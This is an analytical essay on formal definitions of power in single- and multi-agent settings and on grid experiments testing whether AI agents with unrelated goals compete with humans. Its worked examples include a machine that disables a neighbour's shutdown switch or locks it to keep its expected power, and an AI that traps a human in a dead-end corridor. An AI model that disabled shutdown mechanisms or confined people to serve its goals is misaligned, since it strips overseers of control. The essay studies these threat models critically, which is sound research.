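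On a stricter definition of power, a person can *secure* an outcome if they have a plan that brings it about whatever everyone else does. Suppose Ana can secure a pizza with anchovies and Ben can secure the same pizza without them. If both carried out their plans, the pizza would both have anchovies and not have them, so at most one of them can have this power. The meek friends avoid the contradiction because none of them could secure anything in this sense. Each could get their way only because the others would let them.

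Whether a gain for Ana is a loss for Ben still depends on where they start. If every topping needs both their votes, each has a veto. If Ana then gets the sole right to place the order, she gains the power to secure anchovies and Ben loses the power to block them. But if the restaurant instead lets them order a pizza each, both can secure their own favourite. Ben can no longer keep anchovies off the table, but he minds only if he cares what Ana eats. So for one agent's gain to be another's loss, they must want things that cannot both happen, rather than just want different things and refuse to defer.

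In Tarsney's model, an outcome can describe the whole world, including Ben's dinner. Two people who insist on their own way can't both have total control over the whole world. But most goals may need far less than total control, and two agents can each have enough control if their goals concern separate parts of the world.

### Which added premise would close the gap

Defenders of the conjecture could add that the resources agents want are rivalrous, that agents have conflicting aims and won't defer, or that others can interfere with the agent's plans. Only the premise about resources leads directly to step 3, and even that premise needs further assumptions.

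Suppose a stream carries enough water for twenty fields, and Ana and Ben each use half. If Ana draws enough for fifteen, Ben has enough for only five, even if she means him no harm. Now suppose the stream carries enough for thirty fields, but Ben's pump can water only ten. The water is still rivalrous, since Ben can't use what Ana has drawn, but she can take enough for fifteen fields without reducing what he can use. Taking a rivalrous resource causes others a loss only when the supply is limited and they could have used what the agent takes. To incapacitate people in Bales's sense, an agent would have to take a great deal of something they need and can't replace.

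Conflicting aims can deprive people of control even when resources are plentiful. The clearest case is disenfranchisement. People and AI systems share one civilisation, so if AI systems can secure its direction whatever people do, people can't secure a different one. But this doesn't show that accumulating resources would give an agent such control, so it doesn't establish step 3.

Conflict also doesn't have to end with one side in permanent control. Read discusses the political theorist Mark Haugaard's account of democratic elections, in which rivals want incompatible things but the loser accepts defeat because the rules preserve its chance of winning next time. An agent that kept to such rules could win power without taking away anyone's ability to remove it. Keeping to them is a limited form of deference, and anyone defending the conjecture needs a reason to think that agents would refuse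 even that.

If others can interfere, an agent may gain by disempowering them even when it has no use for their resources. Consider the version of the workshop in which building allows five products and taking the neighbour's generator allows four. Suppose the neighbour also has a switch that would permanently shut down the machine, and will use it with probability r if the machine builds. With shutdown again worth ½, the machine's expected POWER from building is ⅚(1 − r) + ½r = ⅚ − r/3. If the switch runs on the neighbour's generator, taking the generator also disables the switch. Assuming the machine always succeeds in taking it, its POWER from taking is ⅘, which is higher than from building once r exceeds 10%.

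| Machine's choice | Expected POWER if r = 0 | Expected POWER if r = 30% | Neighbour's options for using power | Neighbour's switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.83 | 0.73 | 3 | Works |
| Take | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | Disabled |
| Build and lock the switch | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3 | Disabled |

When r is 0, the machine has nothing to gain from disempowering its neighbour, even though the switch works perfectly. The neighbour's ability to interfere gives the machine a motive to disempower it only if the machine expects the neighbour to use that ability against it, usually because the two want different things. This premise therefore works together with the one about conflicting aims.

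The motive also does not have to lead to the larger seizure. If the machine can lock the switch at no cost, building and locking is at least as good for it as either alternative, whatever r is. The neighbour keeps all three uses of the generator and loses only power over the machine. That may be the more serious loss, because without the switch the neighbour may have no way to stop the machine from taking the generator later. A neighbour who foresees this has a reason to use the switch while it still works.

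## Power in games, from fixed totals to shared goals

In the workshop example, the neighbour used the switch with a fixed probability r. A real neighbour would decide when to use it based on what the machine was doing. When both sides choose, each side's power depends on the other's behaviour. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to this case and proves a theorem about the players' total POWER.

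Stavrianos and Turner open with the example of a team project. If your teammates do whatever you ask, you can get the best possible result, and if they try to sabotage you, you get the worst. Usually they have goals of their own, and your power is somewhere in between. In the comments on the post, Turner recalled first trying to define power as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts, much like the power to *secure* an outcome. The two instead settled on what a player can attain given what the others are actually doing.

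They use a *Bayesian game*. Each player first learns their own *type*, which determines what they want, but may know only the probabilities of the other players' types. Then everyone acts at once. A player's strategy gives the probability of each action for each type, and a *strategy profile*, written σ, lists one strategy for every player. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, a, σ₋ᵢ) be the payoff that player i, with type tᵢ, expects from action a when the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. Then:

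POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over actions a of fᵢ(tᵢ, a, σ₋ᵢ) ]

E is the average over the player's possible types. The other players' strategies now take the place of the state. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so Ana can change Ben's power by changing her strategy, but she can't change her own power.

### Why the powers add up to at least the total

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same number c however everyone plays. Stavrianos and Turner proved that the players' powers then add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

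1. Let Uᵢ be the payoff player i expects from following its actual strategy. That strategy may mix several actions, and the best action pays at least as much as any mixture, so POWER(i, σ) ≥ Uᵢ.
2. Adding this up over all players, total power is at least the total expected payoff.
3. Every way of playing the game pays out c in all, so the total expected payoff is c, and total power is at least c.
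4. The two totals are equal only if POWER(i, σ) = Uᵢ for every player. This means that every player, whatever their type, uses only actions that are best against the others' strategies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The gap between a player's power and its expected payoff is its *regret*, the amount it could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. Game theorists already had a name for the sum of these gaps. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, calls it NashConv, and *ApproxED* (2023), on a method for finding equilibria, notes that it is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. So in any game, constant-sum or not:

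total power = total expected payoff + total regret

The constant-sum assumption fixes the first term on the right. Without it, total power can rise or fall because the players together produce more or less.

The assumption also restricts what the players can want. If Ana's type changed how much she valued an outcome while Ben's type stayed the same, her payoff would change and his would not, so the total could not stay at c. Ana's goal can therefore vary only if Ben's varies in exactly the opposite way. If their types were independent, like goals drawn separately at random, their payoffs could not depend on their types at all. The theorem assumes completely opposed interests, so it doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals are rivals.

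### Matching pennies

Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if their choices match, the opponent gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always add up to c = 1. Suppose the matcher plays heads 80% of the time and the opponent plays heads 70% of the time. The matcher's best reply is always to play heads, which wins 70% of the time, so the matcher's power is 0.7. The opponent's best reply is always to play tails, which wins 80% of the time, so the opponent's power is 0.8. Their powers add up to 1.5, even though only one of them can win each round.

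| Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads | Matcher's power | Opponent's power | Total power | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first row, the matcher expects 0.62 and could get 0.7, while the opponent expects 0.38 and could get 0.8. Their regrets, 0.08 and 0.42, add up to the extra 0.5. Stavrianos and Turner give the example of two beginners at chess. Either would win easily by playing perfectly against the other's current play, so both have the power to win, even though they can't both win the same game.

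As the players improve, this extra power disappears. If the matcher in the first row switches to 50% heads, the opponent's power falls from 0.8 to 0.5, because the matcher no longer has a bias that the opponent can exploit. The matcher's power stays at 0.7, so the matcher has not seized the power the opponent lost. In the discussion, Stavrianos accepted that improving your actions lowers your opponents' power but has no effect on your own.

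The reverse can happen too. If both players start at 50% and only the matcher drifts to 80%, the opponent's power rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the matcher's stays at 0.5. Total power grows even though the players' interests are completely opposed. The matcher's expected payoff doesn't fall either, until the opponent takes advantage of the mistake.

Stavrianos and Turner draw from the theorem a broader principle of *power-scarcity*, which holds that in games with several agents, one player's gain in power tends to reduce another's. They suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. The theorem supports this only at equilibrium, where the total is fixed. Even there, each player's payoff in a two-player constant-sum game is the same in every equilibrium, so power cannot move between the players unless the game changes.

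Suppose the matcher gets a device that shows the opponent's coin in half of the rounds. At the new equilibrium, the matcher copies the coin when it is visible and otherwise plays heads half the time, which wins 75% of rounds. The matcher's power rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the opponent's falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Here one player's gain is the other's loss, but that result requires opposed interests, a total that stays the same when the device arrives, and optimal play by both players before and after.

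### Whether the result was obvious

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, found the theorem underwhelming because it seemed obvious that, if not everyone can win, one player's better play leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that the result had been a surprise. Turner had expected total power to be constant however people played, and had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. Turner also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems.

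After rereading the post, Shimi suggested that Turner's first intuition had treated power as whether a player will win, whereas POWER measures how well the player could do if everyone else kept their strategies fixed, so several players can each have a winning move. Shimi had missed this point at first and became somewhat more enthusiastic on seeing it, but still wanted a better case for why the definition mattered. Turner's first expectation would have been correct for the earlier definition, at least with two players. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee 0.5 against any opponent, and those guarantees add up to 1 however the two are playing.

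Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, disliked that total power is higher when everyone plays worse. Kokotajlo suggested measuring "useful power" by a player's share of the total, which is a measure of relative power. Turner thought it misleading to force a changing quantity into a fixed total. The first row of the table supports Turner, because the matcher has 47% of the total power but wins 62% of the time, so the share doesn't show who is doing better.

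Another reader asked whether power-scarcity holds when the payoffs don't add up to a constant. Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture and that only the limiting cases had been worked out. It is also difficult to apply this work to trained AI systems. According to a note later added to Turner's own copy of the post, it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying a system's goals, since rewards in training change a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goals.

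### When everyone wants the same thing

Common-payoff games are at the opposite extreme. For example, suppose Ana and Ben, who own their farm jointly, each have a day to spend repairing one of two pumps, and either repair needs both people. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they both work on the large pump, 0.6 if they both work on the small pump, and 0 if they work on different pumps.

| Ana repairs | Ben repairs | Ana's power | Ben's power | Payoff to each |
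|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small | Small | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Large | Small | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

If they move together from the small pump to the large one, both gain 0.4 in power, so power-scarcity fails here even between two equilibria. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that total power always reaches its maximum when the players have identical rewards. The small pump is a counterexample, because working on it together is an equilibrium (neither can gain by switching alone) but total power is 1.2 instead of the maximum of 2.

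Shared goals don't prevent disempowerment either. If Ana and Ben both intend to repair the large pump but Ana goes to the small one by mistake, Ben's power falls from 1 to 0.6. Ana wanted the same harvest as Ben, and she gains nothing.

If Ana can repair the large pump alone and Ben can only watch, Ben's POWER is 1, the maximum, as long as she repairs it, although he has no choice to make. POWER measures the payoff a player can get, including the part that other people provide. A person whose wishes a capable AI system always carried out would therefore have high POWER, even if that person could do nothing when the system stopped. Such a person could still be disenfranchised in the sense used in the previous section.

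### Between rivalry and shared goals

Most situations fall between the two extremes, like the farmers pumping from a shrinking pond. Say Ana and Ben each get 2 if both pump slowly and 1 if both pump fast. If only one pumps fast, that farmer gets 3 and the other gets 0. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by pumping fast whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both pump slowly than if they both pump fast.

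While both pump slowly, each has a power of 3, because each could get 3 by switching to fast pumping. If Ana switches, Ben's power falls to 1, because the most he can now get is 1, by also pumping fast. Ana's payoff rises from 2 to 3, but her power stays at 3. When Ben switches too, her power also falls to 1. Total power has dropped from 6 to 2 because both players lost power, whereas power-scarcity describes a transfer of power from one player to another.

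In a follow-up, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, Stavrianos looked for a number that would place such games on the scale between full opposition and full agreement, and so predict how scarce power would be. The proposal begins with two inequalities:

total payoff now ≤ highest total payoff possible ≤ sum of each player's own highest payoff

The first gap is what the players lose by failing to coordinate. The second is what they lose because they can't all have their favourite outcome at once. Stavrianos measures alignment, α, as the negative of the second gap. In the repair game, α is 2 − 2 = 0, the highest value it can have, even if both players are stuck on the small pump. At the pond, the best total is 4 and the individual bests add up to 6, so α is −2.

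Matching pennies has the same α as the farmers' game, −2, if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, even though only the farmers can gain by cooperating. Stavrianos calls the match a coincidence caused by arbitrary choices of payoff size. With payoffs of 1 and 0, as in the table above, α for matching pennies is −1, though nobody would play any differently. Adding a very unlikely outcome with a huge payoff, such as a lottery win, can also change α drastically. Stavrianos also tried covariance, which measures whether the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together. But covariance is always zero when the players don't randomise, however well or badly their interests match.

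The follow-up ends with the question of how this connects to power-scarcity. Part of an answer follows from the identity for total power. At an equilibrium nobody has any regret, so total power equals total payoff and can't exceed the highest total payoff possible. If the players' individual bests are held fixed, a larger conflict of interest therefore lowers the ceiling on total power at equilibrium. At the pond, the ceiling is 4 but the actual total is 2. The ceiling also gives no information about how the players divide the power or whether one took it from another.

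Economists have analyzed games that mix conflict and shared interest by splitting them into parts. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, showed that every game in which players choose simultaneously breaks down into four components: a common-interest part, a zero-sum part, a part equivalent to both kinds of game, and a part that doesn't affect strategy. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, used a unique split into a zero-sum game and a common-interest game to measure how close the original game is to each.

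One simple way to split a two-player game is to treat half the total payoff as each player's common part and the rest of each player's payoff as the result of a contest. If Ana switches to fast pumping while Ben pumps slowly, her common part falls from 2 to 1.5, but she gains 1.5 in the contest. Her net gain is 1, so she pumps fast.

A player's power in the whole game isn't always the sum of her powers in the contest and the common part, so it can't be found by applying the constant-sum theorem to the contest and treating the common part separately. When both farmers pump fast, Ana could get 1.5 in the common part by slowing down, and she gets 0 in the contest by pumping fast. She can't do both, and her power in the whole game is 1. Because a player's best action for one part may be the wrong action for the other, a measure of how competitive a game is doesn't by itself determine how much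 power anyone has.

### Power as influence on the outcome

In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos also tried measuring how much a player's action changes the expected value of some numerical outcome, such as Ben's payoff. The IMPACT of an action is the expected outcome once we know the action, minus the expected outcome when we know only the things that directly influenced the action. Because the outcome can be another player's payoff, IMPACT is closer to power over others than POWER is.

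Suppose ten people each flip a fair coin and the outcome is the number of heads. Each head raises the expected total by ½ and each tail lowers it by ½, so each person's IMPACT has a variance of ¼. The ten variances add up to 2.5, which is also the variance of the outcome. Stavrianos proved that the sum of the variances of all the IMPACTs never exceeds the variance of the outcome. This result, called IMPACT-scarcity, differs from the theorem about POWER in that it needs no assumption about whether the players' interests conflict.

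The total can fall well short of that limit. If everybody wins when the number of heads is odd, each person's IMPACT is zero, because knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict whether the number of heads will be odd, even though the ten coins together determine the outcome. In another example, a referee flips a coin, the players all shout the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. The referee's coin has all the IMPACT, because the shouts add no information once we know how it landed.

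These examples show that IMPACT can separate causing an outcome from merely going along with it, but it is a poor measure of control. An action that follows with certainty from what came before has no IMPACT. If Ana always closes the gate on Ben's stream, her action has no IMPACT on his harvest, but if she decides by flipping a coin each morning, it has a large IMPACT. Yet she doesn't seem to have less power over him when she always closes the gate. The theorem also doesn't imply that one player's influence reduces another's, because players can increase the variance of the outcome. Stavrianos conjectured that IMPACT corresponds to a change in POWER, but described the idea as far from precise.

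### When AI systems play on people's behalf

These models treat every player as someone whose power matters in its own right. In practice, people may hand decisions to AI systems that then deal with one another. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this with *principals*, who are people, and *agents*, who are machines. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The principals can lose out because an agent doesn't serve its own principal, which is a problem of control, or because the agents work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues split each of these into alignment and capability:

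| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How near an agent comes to its best response to the others |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match one another's | How far the agents avoid the losses that come from acting selfishly |

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but congestion lowers these to 3 and 0 if both choose the same road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so two capable but uncooperative cars both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beach road, they would average 4. They could average 6 only if each had the motorway to itself, which is impossible. The gap between 4 and 6 is what α measures, except that Sourbut and colleagues average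 over players instead of summing. They prove that this gap shrinks to zero as the agents' preferences come to match. Their measure of alignment between agents also adjusts for the size of the payoffs, so doubling everyone's payoffs no longer changes it.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that every combination of their values occurs in some game. Greater capability therefore doesn't determine whether agents' interests conflict, so the prediction that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter needs conflict as a separate premise.

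Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible. The limit is the sum of the losses from agents that don't share their principals' preferences, from agents' individual mistakes and from failures to cooperate, plus a term for differences in how much weight the principals get. Doing well on only some of these isn't enough. Even if every agent is perfectly loyal and plays its best response, the game's only equilibrium can leave the principals with almost none of what they could have gained.

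The weighting term affects the relative power of people. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents are both perfectly loyal and cooperate to maximise the sum of their own payoffs, but Ana's agent counts each tonne of her harvest as 10 and Ben's agent counts each tonne of his as 1. The agents will give up five tonnes of Ben's harvest to gain one of Ana's. Both agents are still loyal, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change what it prefers. Ben does badly even though the result is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

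Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with all four measures. Alignment affected payoffs more than capability did, and they attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. In another test, on 100 random games, they found alignment much easier to estimate from observed play than capability. To judge capability, an observer needs to know what the agents could have achieved, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal this.

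All these results concern how well the principals fare. The principals have no actions, so the model can't represent them losing the ability to act, and they might fare very well while having no influence over the outcome. Sourbut and colleagues note that the model could be extended to let principals act.

Some later work builds a person's ability to choose into the measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals, given the other players' likely behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out axioms for combining these abilities into one number, whatever the structure of the game. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. If Ben can choose any of eight crops, he has 3 bits. If Ana always grows his favourite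 for him and he can't change that, he has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whereas his POWER would be at its maximum.

The axioms also make power additive across parts of life that don't affect one another. If Ben can separately choose between two ways to spend his evenings, he gains another bit. The axioms allow one person to gain bits without anyone else losing any. Suppose Ana and Ben each have four crops to choose from, or 2 bits. By pooling their seed they could both have eight, raising the total from 4 bits to 6. If Ana instead took all the seed, leaving Ben a single crop, she would have 3 bits and he would have none. She would gain the same 1 bit as from pooling, but the total would fall to 3.

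## Grid experiments with a human and a faster-learning AI

In the previous section's games, the players act once and receive their payoffs. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022; the username belongs to Simon Suo) instead let two agents move around a shared grid and calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions. Their posts were the main early attempt to test experimentally whether agents with unrelated goals end up in conflict over power. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, though both are simple simulated agents. The two act simultaneously, each moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put at each step.

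### Letting the human learn first

Single-agent POWER uses the best policy for each goal, but when two agents are learning, each one's best policy depends on the other's. Even if we assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium, POWER can differ from one equilibrium to another, as it did with Ana and Ben's two pumps, and the game doesn't determine which value to use.

Harris and simonsdsuo avoid this problem by having the agents learn one after the other:

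1. Draw a reward function for each agent from a joint distribution, which determines how closely their goals are related.
2. Find the human's best policy for its reward function while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy.
4. Find the AI's best policy for its own reward function, given the frozen human.
5. Calculate how much reward each agent can now expect from every pair of positions, and average the results over many draws.

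At steps 2 and 4 the other agent's behaviour is fixed, so each is an ordinary single-agent problem with one optimal value. Writing H for the human, A for the AI and π for a policy, the two measures are:

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s) ]

Here s is a *joint state* (a pair of positions), and V is the discounted reward an agent expects from s when the two follow these policies. This order is used because a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to the AI to stand still, much as nature seems to stand still while people learn.

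The two formulas look alike but measure different things, because the AI uses the best policy available to it, while the human keeps the policy that was best when the AI moved at random. POWER_H therefore measures how well the human does with that earlier policy once the AI is capable, when the policy may be a poor one. Stavrianos and Turner's definition instead assumes that a player makes its best reply. A low POWER_H can mean that the human has few good options, or that it has good ones and doesn't use them.

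*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* later used a similar order, also to avoid the problem of multiple equilibria. Its robot works out how each human will behave before choosing its own policy. The human in the grid experiments never considers that the AI might have goals, but the humans in the later paper expect the robot to take the worst action that it hasn't committed itself to avoiding. The robot can therefore increase their power by making commitments, such as promising to respond to certain spoken commands in certain ways.

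### Nine cells and 81 joint states

The first two-agent experiments used a 3 × 3 grid. The agents could pass through each other and share a cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. An agent had three possible moves in a corner, four at an edge and five in the centre, including staying put.

When the two agents had identical rewards in every joint state, their POWERs were also identical, with a correlation of 1. This follows from the definitions, because the agents always receive the same reward at the same time. Less obviously, the human gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER was 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swapped positions. The AI has the same rewards as the human and knows what the human will do, so it makes better use of the central position, and the human's POWER includes the benefit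 of the AI's actions, as Ben's did when he watched Ana repair the large pump.

With independent rewards, the human's POWER was again higher in the centre, but it now fell when the AI was in the centre too. The AI's POWER also rose with its own options, and hardly changed with the human's position. Across the 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5. Harris and simonsdsuo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*, meaning that when two agents have unrelated goals, the joint states one values highly tend to be worth little to the other. They expect such agents to compete on average, even though their goals are not opposed.

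They then asked how much the goals must have in common to remove the effect. They gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, so β is the correlation between the rewards. As β increased, the correlation between the agents' POWERs rose from −0.5 to 1, reaching zero at a β of about 0.2.

A β of 0.2 means that one AI in five shares the human's goals completely and the other four have unrelated goals, not that every AI has goals slightly like the human's. Each POWER is then a weighted average, with a weight of 20% on its value under identical rewards and 80% on its value under independent ones. A different method, such as mixing a little of the human's reward into every AI's reward, could give a different threshold. The experimenters say that the curve depends strongly on the method.

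They also warn that correlation is a poor measure of alignment. Two agents' rewards can be highly correlated overall even if the AI's few favourite states are the human's least favourite. An AI that heads for its favourite state will then take the human to one of the states the human likes least.

### Why the human loses when the AI has more moves

On this small grid, neither agent could block the other, push it or take anything from it, yet the human did worse when the AI had more options. In a note to their last post, Harris and simonsdsuo explain that the agents affected each other through their rewards. They drew each agent's reward separately for every joint state, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced new rewards in every cell it could move to. It is as if Ben loved working in the wheat field while Ana was by the stream, hated working there while she was in the barn, and had a separate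 feeling about working there for every other place she might be.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that only the next step's reward counts, that the human has m possible moves and that the AI has k. The human learned its policy while the AI moved at random, so for each of its own moves it averages the rewards over the AI's k moves, and picks the move with the best average. The AI then picks the move that is best for itself. Its rewards are unrelated to the human's, so from the human's point of view this choice is as good as random. This gives:

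- human's POWER = the expected largest of m averages, each taken over k random numbers between 0 and 1
- AI's POWER = the expected largest of k such numbers = k/(k + 1)

For a human with four possible moves, the results are:

| Where the AI is | AI's moves | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in one cell | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Dead end | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
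| Three-way junction | 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The human has the same four moves in every row, but it loses POWER because an average over more random numbers tends to be closer to ½, which makes its best and worst moves differ less in value.

A larger experiment by Harris and simonsdsuo gave similar numbers. Their maze had 31 open cells, and so 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. With a discount factor of 0.1, the next step accounts for 90% of the weight in POWER, so looking one step ahead is nearly enough. In their example, with the human in the same cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when it was at a junction. The correlation across the maze was about −0.54. On the small grid, the one-step calculation gives a correlation of about −0.6, a little stronger than the −0.5 they found.

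The human loses POWER here because it cares where the AI goes but can't predict the AI's moves. An AI that kept moving at random would reduce the human's POWER by exactly as much, so the AI's skill plays no part in the loss. If the human could see the AI's next cell before choosing its own, the human's POWER would be 0.80 in every row. The AI doesn't have this problem because it knows the human's policy, which explains why the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is.

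The calculation is more complicated when the agents look further ahead, because they can then travel to joint states they like and stay there. But the one-step case shows that a clear negative correlation can arise when neither agent takes or blocks anything.

### If each agent cares only about its own cell

Suppose we change only the rewards, so that the human's depends on the human's cell and the AI's on the AI's cell. The agents can still pass through each other. Where the human goes next depends only on its own moves, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. The AI's position and policy therefore drop out of the human's value altogether, and the human's drop out of the AI's. If h is the human's cell and a is the AI's:

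POWER_H(h, a) = f(h) and POWER_A(h, a) = g(a)

Every human position occurs once with every AI position. The average of the product of the two POWERs, f(h) × g(a), over all joint states therefore equals the average of f times the average of g. This makes the correlation between the two POWERs exactly zero, both in the small grid and in the maze, however far ahead the agents look.

It would hold even if both agents liked the same cells. Two people who love the view from the same hilltop can both enjoy it if there is room for both and neither minds company. The same change therefore removes both the negative correlation that unrelated goals produced in the small grid and the positive correlation that a shared taste for certain cells produced there.

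So unrelated goals alone don't imply instrumental misalignment by default. In the experiments without blocking, agents must also care about what the others do. That assumption isn't absurd, since people care about much more than their own position. Ben may mind if Ana opens a pig farm next door, even if she never enters his land. And an AI that reshaped a civilisation would affect almost everything people care about.

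But drawing a separate reward for every joint state makes this concern as strong as it could be. Each agent's reward depends as much on the other's position as on its own, so a single step by one changes the other's reward in every position. Most of what Ana does on an ordinary day makes no difference to Ben. For more realistic goals, the correlation would probably be between zero and the reported values, but these experiments don't show where. Harris and simonsdsuo suggest trying other distributions, since real rewards are sparser than the ones they drew and a few are often far larger than the rest.

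### When the agents can get in each other's way

In their last set of experiments, Harris and simonsdsuo stopped the agents from occupying the same cell, so an agent in a corridor blocks it. This leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states in the maze. The rewards are still independent.

| Discount factor | POWER correlation, sharing allowed | POWER correlation, sharing forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
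| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, blocking made the correlation less negative. In the example with the AI in the corridor, the AI is next to the human and blocks its way, which lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. With the AI at the junction, the human's POWER barely changed, from 0.653 to 0.651. The AI also had less POWER when it was next to the human, so being close together lowered POWER for both. The experimenters describe the agents as collaborating to avoid each other, but each agent pursues whatever reward it was given and isn't trying to maintain its POWER, though being apart tends to help both.

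For far-sighted agents, blocking made the correlation more negative because of one dead-end corridor in a corner of the maze. If the human is in one of two cells there and the AI is two steps from being able to block the exit, the AI may be able to trap the human. The human's POWER is much lower in those two cells, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in them. The effect appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

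Here the AI has power over the human in the ordinary sense, since it can decide whether the human gets out. But to keep the human in, the AI has to stay at the exit and give up its own freedom of movement, so its POWER is higher when it could block the exit than when it is blocking it. Similarly, Ana gains from being able to close the open gate in her dam, even if she never does.

The reward structure suggests why trapping the human is useful even to an AI whose goals have nothing to do with the human's. The AI's reward depends on where the human is, so controlling the human's position helps the AI reach the combinations of positions that it is rewarded for and stay in them. If the AI's reward depended only on its own cell, trapping the human would help only by keeping the human out of the AI's way, and the AI would have to stand guard to do it. The corridor therefore shows that an agent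 can gain from the ability to confine another, but the gain probably comes largely from rewards that make the other's position matter so much.

### From opposed values to actual losses

Even a strong negative correlation would not show that the AI seizes anything. Seizure is something an agent does, whereas the correlation compares the values of all joint states, with equal weight on those the agents would often visit and those they would avoid. Consider three states:

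| State | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First alternative | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Second alternative | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The correlation is about −0.29 and the agents disagree about which alternative is better, yet moving from the start to either one increases POWER for both.

A positive correlation can also hide a conflict. Harris and simonsdsuo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them. The friends may both benefit from building together, so what is good for one is usually good for the other. But once one has mined a block of gold, the other can't mine it.

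To find out whether the AI seizes power from the human in the grids, someone would have to follow the agents' actual moves and compare the human's POWER with what it would have been had the AI acted differently. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a later paper on AI assistants, makes this kind of comparison by measuring a bystander's loss relative to a reference assistant. In the maze, the natural place to start would be the dead-end corridor, where one could count how often the AI traps the human and measure what the human loses when it does.

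Some public accounts of the experiments went further than the results. In *New Research*, Jeremie Harris introduced a podcast interview about them with Edouard Harris, the first author of the posts and his co-founder at Gladstone AI, where the work was done. The introduction calls the work "the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI" and says it provides evidence that advanced AI and humans will compete over resources and power by default. But the grids contain no resources to compete over, except the cells themselves when sharing is forbidden. The AI also pursues one reward function at a time rather than POWER, which the experimenters calculate by averaging over many reward functions.

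In their posts, Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on examples, not a systematic study. They report that the results depend fairly strongly on how the AI behaves while the human learns. If the AI follows a fixed rule during that stage instead of moving at random, the human becomes easier to exploit later. They also say their setting models the extreme case in which the AI learns vastly faster than people, and is a poor guide to the earlier period when people could still adapt to what the AI does.

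The AI also knows everything relevant about how the human will act. One reader asked about two agents who want to build exactly the same house but can't see into each other's minds. Each might reason that it must survive for the house to be built properly, and so start protecting itself and gathering resources, and the two could end up fighting over those resources. The experimenters replied that their model offered little insight into such cases. So perfectly aligned goals guarantee perfect agreement about POWER only under the conditions they assumed.

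Later in October 2022, Gladstone AI open-sourced POWERplay, the software behind the experiments. It estimates the POWER of one or two agents in a simulated environment, can reproduce every figure in the posts, and lets researchers design their own environments and policies.

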